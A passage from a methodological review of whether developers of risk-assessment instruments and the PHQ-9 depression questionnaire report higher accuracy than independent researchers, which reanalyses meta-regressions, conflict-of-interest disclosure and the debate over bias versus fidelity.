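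The practical obstacles to registering accuracy studies are not large. *Facilitating prospective registration of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2017) explains where and how to register them, drawing on a survey of 16 major registries. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* lists STARD for Registration, a reporting guideline written for this purpose. Registration is harder to apply to studies of risk-assessment instruments when the data already exist. A researcher with a file of old assessments and reconviction records can calculate the AUC in an afternoon and then decide whether to register the study. Registration is then informative only if the researcher registers before getting access to the outcomes and whoever holds the records can confirm the date of access.

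## Testing whether developers report higher accuracy for their own instruments

To test whether a tool's developers report better results than other people do, an analyst groups the validation studies by who carried them out and compares the results. Neither a search for missing studies nor a funnel plot can show this difference. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to decide who counts as a developer and to find enough developer studies for the comparison to be informative.

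### Deciding who counts as a developer

Anyone who wrote a tool's manual clearly counts as a developer, but other people may have a smaller stake. Singh and colleagues point out that translators usually work with the developers' permission and end up with a kind of ownership of the tool in their own country. A developer's colleagues and former students may share the developer's faith in the tool, and a company with an interest in it may pay for studies.

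The analyst should define developer affiliation before looking at any results, because someone who first tries several reasonable definitions may be drawn to the one with the most striking result. The choice of definition can change the result substantially. In psychotherapy trials, Dragioti and colleagues found a ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.72) when an author had developed the therapy, but the effect was weaker or absent when the author had only trained or only supervised the therapists.

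One person can code developer involvement from the author lists, acknowledgements and funding statements, with the results hidden, and a second person can repeat the coding as a check. Each tool's result within a study gets its own code. If the creators of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) test it alongside the HCR-20, only the VRAG result is a developer's result. But the HCR-20 result isn't really independent, because the VRAG's creators may hope that the HCR-20 does worse. It is safest to put such results in a separate category.

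The analyst should also exclude the sample on which the developers built the tool, as Singh and colleagues did. Accuracy is inflated in that sample, which nearly always favours the developers, so including it would be enough to create a gap between their results and those of independent researchers.

### Comparing the groups

The simplest test is to pool the developers' studies and the independent researchers' studies separately, then divide the developers' diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) by the independent researchers' DOR. A ratio of 1 means no difference. To see whether chance could explain a ratio other than 1, the analyst subtracts one log DOR from the other and divides the result by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two log DORs' squared standard errors.

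A meta-regression makes the same comparison with all the studies in one model:

log DOR = α + β × *D* + *u* + *e*

Here *D* is 1 for a developer's sample and 0 for an independent one, *u* is the real variation between samples, with variance τ², and *e* is chance error. The ratio of the two DORs is the exponential of β. This approach lets the analyst add other features, such as the age of the people assessed or the type of offence, so that β estimates the difference between developers' and independent samples that are alike in those respects.

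The last step is to repeat the analysis with the other definitions of a developer, and with other cutoffs if the tool has them, then report the results of every version.

### The test on nine violence-risk instruments

Singh and colleagues ran the main test of this kind for risk-assessment instruments. They searched for studies of nine commonly used instruments published between 1966 and 2011, including grey literature. Few papers printed the four counts needed to calculate a DOR, so the team requested the counts for 164 studies and received them for 52. Another 31 studies had printed the counts, which brought the total to 83 studies, with 104 samples and 30,165 people.

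About two-thirds of the requests therefore failed, which could have biased the comparison. To check, Singh and colleagues converted the published results for most of the missing samples into Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of reoffenders and others, measured in standard deviations. The median was 0.67 for the samples they could not obtain and 0.74 for those they could. If scores are normally distributed, these medians correspond to AUCs of 0.68 and 0.70, so the instruments were only slightly more accurate in the samples they obtained.

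This check is more reassuring about the data as a whole than about the developers, because only 12 of the 104 samples came from a study with a developer among its authors. If developers had withheld their weaker data and everyone else had responded at random, the overall medians would hardly have changed. A more useful check would compare response rates and missing results between developers and independent researchers.

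The pooled DOR was 6.22 in the developers' samples (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). If the DOR is the same at every cutoff, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.68. That difference of 0.09 is slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst of the four instruments that Ogonah and colleagues ranked for violent reoffending. Taken at face value, it would mean that reported accuracy depends at least as much on who ran the study as on which of those four instruments was studied.

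### How strong the statistical evidence is

The meta-regression gave β = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.36, so *z* is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.02. The two pooled DORs and their confidence intervals seem to give much stronger evidence. On the log scale they differ by 0.70, and their standard errors are about 0.145 for the developers and 0.117 for the independent researchers. The standard error of the difference is therefore 0.186, which gives a *z* of 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.0002, a hundredth of the published one.

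These two tests give different results mainly because they treat variation between samples differently. The subgroup analysis estimates τ² separately for each group. The developers' results agreed so closely that their τ² was zero. Their Q was 3.94 with a p-value of 0.95, which implies 11 samples, so one of the 12 was probably missing from this analysis. The independent results varied widely, with a Q of 463 and an I² of 82%, which imply 83 samples and a τ² of roughly 0.9.

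The meta-regression estimates a single τ² for the developers' and independent samples, and the 83 independent samples largely determine it. A typical developer's sample had a sampling variance of about 0.23. Adding the τ² of 0.9 raises the standard error of the developers' average from 0.145 to about 0.32. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then about 0.34, close to the published 0.36.

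The larger τ² also gives small samples more weight, which probably explains why the ratio is 2.3 in the meta-regression but 2.0 when calculated directly from the two pooled DORs. If so, the developers' smaller samples had higher DORs than their larger ones. This could be a sign of unpublished studies, but 11 samples are too few to say much about it.

Neither test treats the variation quite correctly. The subgroup analysis treats a τ² of zero, estimated from 11 samples, as certain, which makes the developers' average look too precise. The meta-regression assumes that developers' results vary as much as independent ones, in which case their Q should have been about 50. The strength of the evidence probably lies between the two. The ratio is 2.0 (interval 1.4 to 2.9) in the subgroup analysis and 2.3 (interval 1.1 to 4.6) in the meta-regression.

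Both intervals may still be too narrow. The developers' 12 samples came from only 10 studies, because a study of two instruments counted as two samples. If a team scores two instruments on the same people, the results are likely to be similar, but both tests treat them as independent.

### Whether the two groups are comparable

The developers and the independent researchers mostly studied different instruments.

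| Instrument | Developers' samples | Translators' samples | Other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| HCR-20 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Static-99 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | 0 | 2 | 19 |
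| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Sexual Violence Risk-20 (SVR-20) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Translators count as independent in the main analysis, so the PCL-R and LSI-R supply 32 of the 92 independent samples and none of the developer samples. The PCL-R measures psychopathic personality. It was not designed to predict violence, but assessors later adopted it for judging risk.

Suppose one instrument has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 6 and another has a DOR of 2.5, no matter who tests them. If developers study only the first and independent researchers study both equally often, the independent average, taken on the log scale, is a DOR of 3.9. The developers' average is about 1.5 times as high, even though both groups would get the same result with the same instrument.

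Part of this problem can be measured in the real data. In independent samples, the DOR was 5.07 for instruments that leave the final rating to the assessor, like the HCR-20, and 2.56 for those that add up weighted items. Half of the developers' samples used the first kind, compared with 28% of the independent ones. This difference in mix alone would make the developers' DOR about 1.16 times the independent one, or roughly a fifth of the gap on the log scale.

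Developers still reported higher accuracy for both kinds of instrument, with a DOR of 8.60 for those that rely on judgment and 5.38 for those that don't. Neither result differed significantly from that of the independent samples, but splitting 12 samples in half leaves very little chance of detecting a difference.

A better test would compare developers with independent researchers within each instrument and then pool the ratios, as Dragioti and colleagues did within each of their meta-analyses. Singh and colleagues could not do this because no instrument had more than three developer studies. Even for the SARA, which had the most developer studies, the comparison would depend on a single independent sample.

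Developers were also more likely to count only violent offences, doing so in nine of their 12 samples (75%), compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples (42%). Most of the nine instruments studied were designed to predict violence or sexual offences, so developers may have been testing them on their intended task while independent researchers used them more broadly.

When Singh and colleagues added the type of offence, the percentage of white participants and the average age to the meta-regression, the coefficient for developers rose from 0.83 to 1.02, with a standard error of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.08. It should have shrunk if those characteristics explained the developers' advantage, as Singh and colleagues suggested they might. The estimate did become less precise. A coefficient 1.85 times its standard error would have a lower p-value in a large dataset, so the model probably included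 only about 20 samples, perhaps because few studies reported all three characteristics.

Some of the reported averages cannot be right. The reported average age is 33.4 in the developers' samples, 40.2 in the independent ones and 32.1 overall, but an overall average must lie between the averages of the two groups. The reported average follow-up is 50.3 months in the developers' samples, 97.4 in the independent ones and 53.7 overall, but the overall figure should be much closer to 97.4 because 92 of the 104 samples were independent. Readers therefore can't use these figures to judge whether the groups were similar.

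### How the result changes with the definitions

Singh and colleagues ran the meta-regression with two definitions of a developer and two ways of collapsing three risk levels into two. The table shows their coefficients converted to ratios of diagnostic odds ratios (DORs).

| Who counts as a developer | "Moderate" counted as higher risk | "Moderate" counted as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the English version | 2.3 (p = 0.02) | 1.4 (p = 0.31) |
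| Authors and translators | 1.5 (p = 0.13) | 0.9 (p = 0.67) |

The top left result, from the main analysis, is the largest of the four and the only significant one. Including translators with developers seems to have reduced the effect because the translators' own results were ordinary. The combined group had a DOR of 4.45, which suggests that the translators' samples alone had a DOR between 3 and 4, close to the independent figure. A translator's stake may be too small to matter, or the developers' advantage may have little to do with having a stake.

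The ratio is smaller when "moderate" counts as low risk, so the developers' advantage may depend on the cutoff for low risk. This is uncertain because the p-value implies an interval for the ratio from about 0.7 to 2.8, which is compatible with both no effect and a doubling.

With a standard error of 0.36, the ratio must reach 2.0 to be significant. If developers' DORs were really 1.5 times as high, a test with this precision would detect the difference only about one time in five, and would overstate it whenever it did. The data therefore support the claim that developers reported higher accuracy more strongly than the claim that they reported twice the accuracy.

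Singh and colleagues also concluded that the effect was specific to peer-reviewed journals (β = 0.79, p = 0.04), which would suggest that the publication process produces the gap. For the grey literature, they reported a coefficient of −1.03, which would mean that developers reported lower accuracy than independent researchers. But the same row lists a higher DOR for developers, 8.73 against 3.07. The logarithm of that ratio is +1.05, close to the reported coefficient but with the opposite sign, so the minus sign is probably an error.

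If the sign is wrong, developers had a larger advantage in the grey literature than in journals. Either way, the developers' grey literature consisted of two conference samples, and the confidence interval for their DOR runs from 2.06 to 36.94, so these data cannot show whether the effect is limited to journals.

Earlier tests had also disagreed. Blair and colleagues found a developer effect for three instruments, and the creators of two of them disputed it. In a 2008 thesis, Guy found no such effect, but she based this on an overlap between the two groups' confidence intervals. Intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so this method misses some real differences.

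### The same test on a depression questionnaire

In *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of test to the depression questionnaire discussed earlier. The studies they reviewed compared the PHQ-9 with a standardized diagnostic interview. Researchers can score the questionnaire either with an algorithm based on the diagnostic criteria for depression or by adding up the answers and applying the standard cutoff of 10.

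Manea and colleagues planned to count a study as allegiant if one of the questionnaire's three developers was an author, if the authors acknowledged working with a developer, or if Pfizer, the drug company that funded the questionnaire's development, paid for the study.

| Scoring method | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, allegiant | 7 | 77% | 94% | 64.40 (34.15 to 121.43) |
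| Algorithm, independent | 20 | 48% | 94% | 15.05 (11.03 to 20.52) |
| Total of 10 or more, allegiant | 5 | 87% | 87% | 49.31 (25.74 to 94.48) |
| Total of 10 or more, independent | 26 | 76% | 88% | 24.96 (14.81 to 42.08) |

The difference is almost entirely in sensitivity. Of 100 people with depression, the algorithm would detect 77 according to the allegiant studies and 48 according to the independent ones. A clinic that read only the allegiant studies would think it had a good screening test, even though the independent studies suggest it would miss about half of its depressed patients.

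For the algorithm, the meta-regression gave a p-value below 0.0001, which is consistent with the confidence intervals in the table (*z* is about 4.0). For the total score, the published p-value is 0.015, but the intervals give a *z* of only 1.6 and a p-value of 0.11, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests. This discrepancy is in the opposite direction from the one for the violence-risk instruments. It probably arises because Manea and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity in one model, then ran the regression on the DOR alone.

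The results for the two scoring methods are not independent either, because three of the five allegiant studies of the total score are also among the seven studies of the algorithm, and a fourth appears to cover the same American primary-care patients as one of the seven.

Manea and colleagues also departed from their own coding rule. They counted one study as allegiant because one of its authors had led an earlier paper with a developer, a connection the rule did not cover. They classed another study, which had funding from Pfizer's Belgian branch, as independent. With only five or seven allegiant studies, moving one or two could change the result noticeably.

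They did not conclude that the developers' involvement had biased the results, and they did not rule it out. They first looked for other differences between the groups:

- **Diagnostic interview.** Nearly all the allegiant studies used the same interview, which many researchers consider the best available. Independent studies used a wider range. When Manea and colleagues kept only the studies with that interview, allegiance still predicted the DOR for both scoring methods (p = 0.01 and 0.02).
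- **Translation.** For the algorithm, all five allegiant studies in other languages used an appropriate translation, compared with 6 of 11 independent ones. The effect remained in studies that used English or an adequate translation.
- **Timing.** Six of the seven allegiant algorithm studies held the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, as did 14 of the 20 independent ones. People's depression can change over a longer gap, which makes a questionnaire look less accurate.
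- **Setting.** The PHQ-9 tends to do worse in hospitals, and more of the independent algorithm studies took place there. For the total score, the allegiant studies had the larger share of hospital settings, yet still reported higher accuracy.
- **Blinding.** For the total score, 21 of the 26 independent studies reported that whoever interpreted the questionnaire did not know the result of the interview. Only three of the five allegiant studies did. Knowing the diagnosis can inflate accuracy.

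The first two checks make it unlikely that the choice of interview or a poor translation explains the whole gap. But Manea and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time, and several small differences could add up. They also suggested that developers may not have published total-score results when the questionnaire did badly at the standard cutoff. They could not use the usual tests for publication bias because each method had fewer than ten allegiant studies.

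Caution about the cause is reasonable, but the difference between developer-affiliated and independent studies is fairly well established for the PHQ-9 algorithm. It matters when comparing the PHQ-9 with another questionnaire, because a pooled diagnostic odds ratio for the PHQ-9 will depend partly on how many of the studies came from its developers or researchers connected to them.

### Developers as authors of reviews

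In *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024) later tested this with meta-analyses instead of individual studies. The meta-analyses covered RNR, a widely used approach to managing offenders that matches the intensity of treatment to a person's risk and directs it at the problems thought to lead to crime. Seven of the pooled results concerned the accuracy of risk-assessment instruments, and four of these came from reviews with a developer of the instrument among the authors.

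The AUC across all seven results was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.69). It fell to 0.64 (0.61 to 0.67) after Fazel and colleagues removed the four developers' results. This drop understates the difference between the two groups because the first figure also includes the other three results. The two intervals imply that the developers' results averaged about 0.69, which is about 0.05 higher than the others.

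This test has the same weakness as the one on violence-risk instruments, but it is more severe here. The seven results covered seven different instruments, so removing the developers' reviews also removed their four instruments, which may have been more accurate than the others. To separate that explanation from developer influence, a researcher would need to find developers' and independent reviews of the same instrument and compare which studies each included.

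In *Significantly off target*, McGuire, Seto and colleagues (2025) called the umbrella review's conclusions scientifically unjustified and misleading. They disagree with the review about the treatment model as a whole, so their paper does not settle whether the difference in AUC is real.

### Whether developers disclose their interest

Readers could allow for a developer's stake more easily if papers disclosed it. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies in which a developer or translator of the instrument was an author, and none of the published papers disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals that published the studies asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have disclosed their interest to a journal that didn't print it.

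Disclosure was inconsistent for the PHQ-9 too. Four of the seven allegiant studies of the algorithm had no conflict of interest statement, and only one acknowledged a connection with a developer. In one paper, the authors reported a grant from Pfizer and declared no conflicts of interest in the same sentence. Newer studies were more likely to include a statement.

Fazel and colleagues cite a report that the LSI-R's creators receive royalties from sales of the instrument and its training materials, and found that the creators' articles consistently failed to disclose this financial interest. A missing or clean conflict of interest statement is therefore uninformative, and comparing the author list with the names on the manual and its translations is a better way to code affiliation.

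People who criticize existing instruments can also have a stake. Seena Fazel co-wrote the 2013 test, the 2024 umbrella review and the ranking by Ogonah and colleagues. He also helped create FoVOx, an instrument for predicting violent crime after discharge from secure hospitals, and declared this in the ranking paper. FoVOx could benefit if older instruments look weak.

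## Bias or better use of the tool

Developers may report higher figures for their own instrument because they are biased toward it or because they use it better than other people do. The debate over risk-assessment instruments began with *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008), which compared studies of the VRAG, the SORAG and the Static-99. All three are actuarial instruments, in which the assessor adds up weighted items. The correlation between scores and reoffending averaged .37 in developers' studies and .28 in independent ones. The gap remained significant even without the initial validation studies.

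These correlations are easier to judge as AUCs. If half the people reoffend and scores follow a normal distribution, the average scores of reoffenders and others differ by 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations. The difference is 0.80 for the developers' studies and 0.58 for the independent ones, which gives AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.66. The gap of 0.05 is modest, but it could change a ranking like the one by Ogonah and colleagues.

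### The dispute over the gap

Part of the gap could come from differences in reoffending rates. For a given AUC, the correlation is highest when half the sample reoffends. An instrument with an AUC of 0.71 would have a correlation of .37 in a sample where 50% reoffended, but only .28 where 16% did. Whole groups of studies are unlikely to differ that much, though a smaller difference could still have contributed. Blair and colleagues found no other design or sample characteristic that significantly affected the results.

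Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Singh and colleagues give confidence intervals of .33 to .41 for the developers' studies and .26 to .31 for the others, which imply a *z* of about 3.7. They criticize the analysis for leaving out unpublished studies and for including overlapping samples, which make the intervals too narrow. But even if every person had appeared in the data twice, *z* would be about 2.6. The more serious risk is that developers published several papers on one favourable group of offenders, which would count several times towards their average.

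Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who helped develop the VRAG and the SORAG, replied in 2010 in *Allegiance or Fidelity?* They argued that fidelity, meaning how closely a study followed the tool's manual, was a better explanation than allegiance. They also reanalysed the studies of their two instruments, adding unpublished ones and removing overlapping samples. According to Singh and colleagues, the AUCs were similar in developers' and independent studies, but Harris and colleagues gave no statistical test. Without one, it is hard to know whether "similar" rules out a gap of 0.05.

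Besides adding and removing studies, Harris and colleagues left out the Static-99 and switched to the AUC, which does not depend on the reoffending rate. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. If the unpublished studies narrowed it, selective publication had probably inflated the developers' average. If the switch to AUCs did, part of the original gap was an artefact of reoffending rates. And if developers' results for the two remaining instruments are no better than other researchers' results, those instruments show no developer advantage that fidelity could explain.

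In the doctoral thesis *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, Guy (2008) tested a wider range of instruments. Most were judgment-based, like the HCR-20.

| Kind of instrument | Who ran the study | Number of results | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-based | Original authors | 20 | 0.67 (0.63 to 0.72) |
| Judgment-based | Translators | 18 | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.76) |
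| Judgment-based | Independent researchers | 68 | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) |
| Actuarial | Original authors | 8 | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) |
| Actuarial | Independent researchers | 60 | 0.66 (0.64 to 0.69) |

Guy ran significance tests, which gave p-values of 0.58 for the judgment-based instruments and 0.44 for the actuarial ones, and concluded that there was no allegiance effect for either kind. Singh and colleagues incorrectly objected that this conclusion relied on overlapping confidence intervals.

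A non-significant result is informative only if the data could have revealed a gap. For the actuarial instruments, the confidence intervals imply a difference of 0.03 in the developers' favour, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.08, which is compatible with both no effect and the 0.05 that Blair and colleagues found. For the judgment-based instruments, the difference between original authors and independent researchers is −0.01 (interval about −0.06 to 0.04), so a gap of 0.05 is unlikely. These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because nearly half the samples supplied results for more than one instrument and Guy treated those results as independent.

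Guy was also connected to developers, since two of her supervisors, Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, co-wrote the HCR-20. Nearly everyone who has tested for this effect in risk assessment has some tie to an instrument or to its critics.

### How careful use could raise accuracy

The fidelity argument has a plausible mechanism. Random mistakes in scoring blur the difference between people who will reoffend and people who won't, and so do mistakes in recording who reoffended. In classical test theory,

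observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcome records),

where reliability is the share of the variation that does not come from error. A team that scores carefully and has complete criminal records will get a higher correlation with the same instrument.

This formula also shows how much scoring error would be needed to explain the gap between the two groups of studies. Suppose the true correlation and the quality of the outcome records were the same in both groups, and the scores in the developers' studies had a reliability of 0.90. Scores in the independent studies would then need a reliability of about 0.52, with nearly half of their variation coming from error, to lower the correlation from .37 to .28. That seems too low for instruments with explicit scoring rules. Researchers had checked agreement between assessors in 56 of the 104 samples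 that Singh and colleagues collected, and it was acceptable in all 56. The careless studies may be among the other 48, though, and two assessors from the same office can agree on the same mistake. Poorer outcome records in independent studies could also explain some of the gap.

Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) argued in *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* that researchers with an allegiance to an instrument tend to reduce both kinds of error. They studied the Level of Service scales, which prison and probation services use to assess offenders' risk and needs. Predictive validity rose with the length of the follow-up and with the investigators' allegiance. Together, these factors raised the average correlation from the .20s through the mid .30s to the .40s, for both men and women. If half the people reoffended, correlations of .25 and .45 would correspond to AUCs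 of about 0.64 and 0.76, a much wider range than in the Blair analysis.

Andrews and colleagues suggested that the allegiance effect came from sound implementation and from agencies that supported risk assessment. They compared the effect to the difference between demonstration projects and routine programmes in offender treatment. This was a hypothesis, and other explanations also fit the pattern.

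- **Reoffending rates.** A longer follow-up gives people more time to reoffend, which usually brings the rate closer to 50% and raises the correlation even if accuracy stays the same. With an AUC of 0.70, the correlation would be about .26 if 15% reoffended and .34 if 40% did.
- **Country.** When the analysis controlled for whether a study was Canadian, the effects of allegiance and follow-up were no longer significant. The scales come from Canada, so allegiance and country may overlap too much for a regression to separate them. Canadian studies might have had better implementation or more accurate reoffending records, or the scales might work less well abroad.

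Bonta, Wormith and the estate of Andrews receive royalties from the scales. They disclosed this in the article, but not in the earlier papers that Fazel and colleagues criticized.

Singh and colleagues tested fidelity more directly by adding assessor training to their meta-regression. The developers' advantage remained significant, and training made almost no difference, multiplying the DOR by 1.04 (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 1.6). Adding agreement between assessors did not remove the advantage either. But researchers reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples, and a report that assessors were trained is little evidence of how good the training was. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the detail to test fidelity properly.

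### How a stake could raise reported accuracy

Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a commentary on the Blair paper, accepted that expertise could explain the gap. People who built a measure may get better information from interviews, score it more accurately and do more to keep assessors to the rules. They suggested calling the gap an "investigator effect", since "allegiance" implies a cause that nobody had established. They also described three ways a developer's stake could produce the gap.

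The first is the file drawer, meaning that developers don't submit disappointing studies. Lilienfeld and Jones cite evidence that effects in published research are generally about a third larger than in unpublished research. A correlation of .37 is also about a third larger than one of .28, but the file drawer might not explain the whole gap. If developers published half their studies, and the published effects were a third larger than the withheld ones, the published average would be only 14% higher than the average of all their studies. That would raise a correlation of .28 to .32, less than halfway to .37, even if independent researchers published everything. To create the whole gap, developers would have to withhold more of their studies, or ones with much smaller effects.

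The second is selective reporting of outcomes within a study. Lilienfeld and Jones cite Chan and Altman's review of medical trials, in which about 20% of outcome measures went unreported. The unreported outcomes were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among authors who insisted they had reported everything, 32% had mentioned an outcome in the methods section and then left it out of the results. In their own work on the Rorschach inkblot test, Lilienfeld and others found that one author had apparently left several negative findings from his dissertation out of a published paper.

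A small amount of selection can have a noticeable effect. Suppose a study follows 100 people, 30 of whom reoffend, and the instrument's true AUC is 0.70. The standard error of the AUC is then about 0.06. The researchers have two outcome measures, such as new arrests and new convictions, that the instrument predicts equally well. If the chance errors in the two AUCs correlate at 0.5 and the researchers report only the higher AUC, they will overstate the AUC by 0.024 on average. With three such measures, the average overstatement is 0.036. This could account for much of a 0.05 gap, even though every number in the paper would be correct.

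The third is what Lilienfeld and Jones call data "massaging". Researchers must decide whether to exclude outliers, what to do about missing data and whether to report subgroups separately. They can make each choice in good faith and still lean towards the result they hope for. They are also more likely to look for errors after a disappointing result, so they correct mistakes that lower accuracy more often than mistakes that raise it.

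Singh and colleagues used only results at the standard cutoffs, so choosing a favourable cutoff can't explain the developers' advantage in their data, but choices about whom to include in the sample still could.

### Whether room for judgment makes a difference

Lilienfeld and Jones proposed comparing instruments that give assessors a lot of leeway with instruments that give them little. If developers have a larger advantage with the first kind, the advantage probably comes from how people administer and score the instrument. If they don't, it probably comes from the analysis or reporting.

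Researchers disagree about whether fidelity should matter more for judgment-based or actuarial instruments. Guy reasoned that a developer's skill should matter more for judgment-based instruments, because actuarial ones have explicit scoring rules. Singh and colleagues reasoned that departures from those strict rules could change an actuarial instrument's results considerably. Fidelity could therefore produce a larger developer effect in either type of instrument, so comparing the two types is a weak test unless researchers commit to a prediction beforehand.

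The data don't show a clear pattern either. In the meta-regressions by Singh and colleagues, developers' DORs were 2.2 times as high as independent ones for actuarial instruments and 1.8 times as high for judgment-based ones. Chance could easily produce the difference between those two ratios.

Patients answer fixed questions on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, so greater skill in scoring is unlikely to explain why studies affiliated with its developers found higher accuracy.

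### When experts know which side they work for

The clearest evidence that a stake can affect scoring comes from court experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files and score the offenders on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

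One of the instruments was the PCL-R, on which the usual threshold for psychopathy is a score of 30. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts scored the three main cases about three points higher than defence experts on average. When every prosecution expert was paired with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. If scores followed a normal distribution and the expert's side had no effect on them, only about one pair in six would show such a gap.

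The differences were smaller on the Static-99, which fits the idea that bias has more effect when experts have more leeway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that the experts were experienced practitioners, so inexperience is not a good explanation.

The experiment shows that experts can score a structured instrument differently when they believe they work for one side. It does not show that developers bias their validation studies, because a developer has a different motive. A prosecution expert may want a particular offender to look dangerous, while a developer wants the instrument to look accurate. If an assessor gave everybody three extra points on the PCL-R, neither the order of the scores nor the AUC would change. To make the instrument look more accurate, the assessor would have to give higher scores to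 people who reoffended and lower scores to people who didn't.

An assessor can do that only by knowing or guessing the outcomes. It therefore matters more whether assessors in developers' studies knew who had reoffended than whether they hoped the instrument would succeed. Guy found some evidence that this knowledge makes a difference. In studies where the violence had happened before the assessment, the average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 in studies that assessed people first and then followed them. Assessors knew the outcomes in five of the 16 samples with the first design and did not know them in one, and it was unclear for the other ten. The higher figure may also arise because many instruments count past violence as a risk factor, which may make them better at identifying people who have already been violent.

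Experts may also differ in how they present a score. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier and colleagues, found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that conveyed the lowest possible risk, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. This resembles selective reporting in research, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the survey did not randomly assign evaluators to a side. Defence lawyers may hire people who already prefer those practices.

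### Telling the explanations apart

The proposed causes lead to different predictions about when the developers' advantage should shrink.

| Proposed cause | What should shrink the advantage |
|---|---|
| Developers withhold poor results | Including every completed study, published or not |
| Developers report or analyse selectively | Having outsiders analyse the full data according to a fixed plan |
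| Assessors' knowledge of outcomes affects scoring | Hiding outcomes from the assessors |
| Developers achieve higher fidelity | Comparing studies with equally accurate scoring, or having developers train independent teams |
| Developers study more suitable people or outcomes | Testing everyone on the same people and the same outcome |

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. An outside organisation would take the case files of people whose later offending is known and remove all information about that offending. It would give the same files to the developers, to independent assessors trained by the developers, and to independent assessors who had only the manual. It would choose the outcome and cutoff beforehand and calculate the accuracy itself. Experienced assessors from none of these teams would rescore a random sample of the files to measure how closely each team had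 followed the manual.

If the developers and the assessors they trained did equally well, and both did better than assessors who had only the manual, that would be good evidence for fidelity, especially if the first two teams also followed the manual more closely in their scoring. If only the developers did better, they would seem to have a skill that their training doesn't pass on. If all three teams did equally well, the gap in published studies would more likely come from withheld studies, selective reporting, knowledge of outcomes or differences between samples.

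The experiment would need far fewer files if every team scored the same ones. If 30% of people reoffended and each team scored different files, the experiment would need roughly 2,300 files per team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75. If the teams instead scored the same files and their AUC estimates correlated at 0.8, about 450 would be enough. Each team would also need several assessors, so that one unusually good or bad scorer could not determine the result.

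An experiment using files could not test interviewing skill. It would still be relevant to much of the existing research, because assessors relied on files alone in 60 of the 104 samples that Singh and colleagues analysed.

Lilienfeld and Jones suggested a less demanding option, in which researchers with opposing allegiances run a study together. They would agree beforehand on the design and on which results would count for or against the instrument. In psychotherapy research, treatment effects tended to be smaller when the first and second authors had more divergent allegiances, although there could be several reasons for this. A joint study would make biased analysis harder, but it couldn't show whether earlier developer studies reported higher accuracy because of bias or fidelity.

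### Why fidelity can still mislead a buyer

If fidelity explains the whole gap, the developers' figures are unbiased, but they apply to use by well-trained and closely supervised assessors. A hospital whose staff attend one training day and score patients between other duties should expect lower accuracy.

Suppose instrument A has an AUC of 0.75 in its developers' studies, where the scores have a reliability of 0.90. Instrument B has an AUC of 0.72 in studies where ordinary hospital staff did the scoring. If the reliability of A's scores falls to 0.60 when ordinary staff use it, the extra error reduces its AUC to about 0.71. A hospital comparing the published figures would choose A, although B would work slightly better there.

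The independent figure can also be wrong for a particular buyer. If independent researchers skipped items or scored from incomplete files, their studies will understate what a well-run service could achieve. A prison service that can pay for thorough training and regular checks on scoring may get close to the developers' results, but it should count that spending as part of the instrument's cost.

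Buyers should therefore look for studies in which the assessors had training, time and records similar to those of their own staff. They can also ask the developer how much accuracy falls when supervision ends. If the developer doesn't know, the buyer can run a small trial in which two staff members independently score the same cases and a trained assessor checks a sample. This would show within weeks whether staff can score the instrument consistently, but it would not measure predictive accuracy, which requires a follow-up.

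## When developers test their own method against rivals

Most of the studies discussed so far tested one tool on one group of people, so differences between the groups could explain why developers reported better results than other researchers. Head-to-head tests avoid that problem because one team runs several tools on the same data. But if the team includes a developer of one of the tools, that developer helps choose the data, the rivals and the measure of success.

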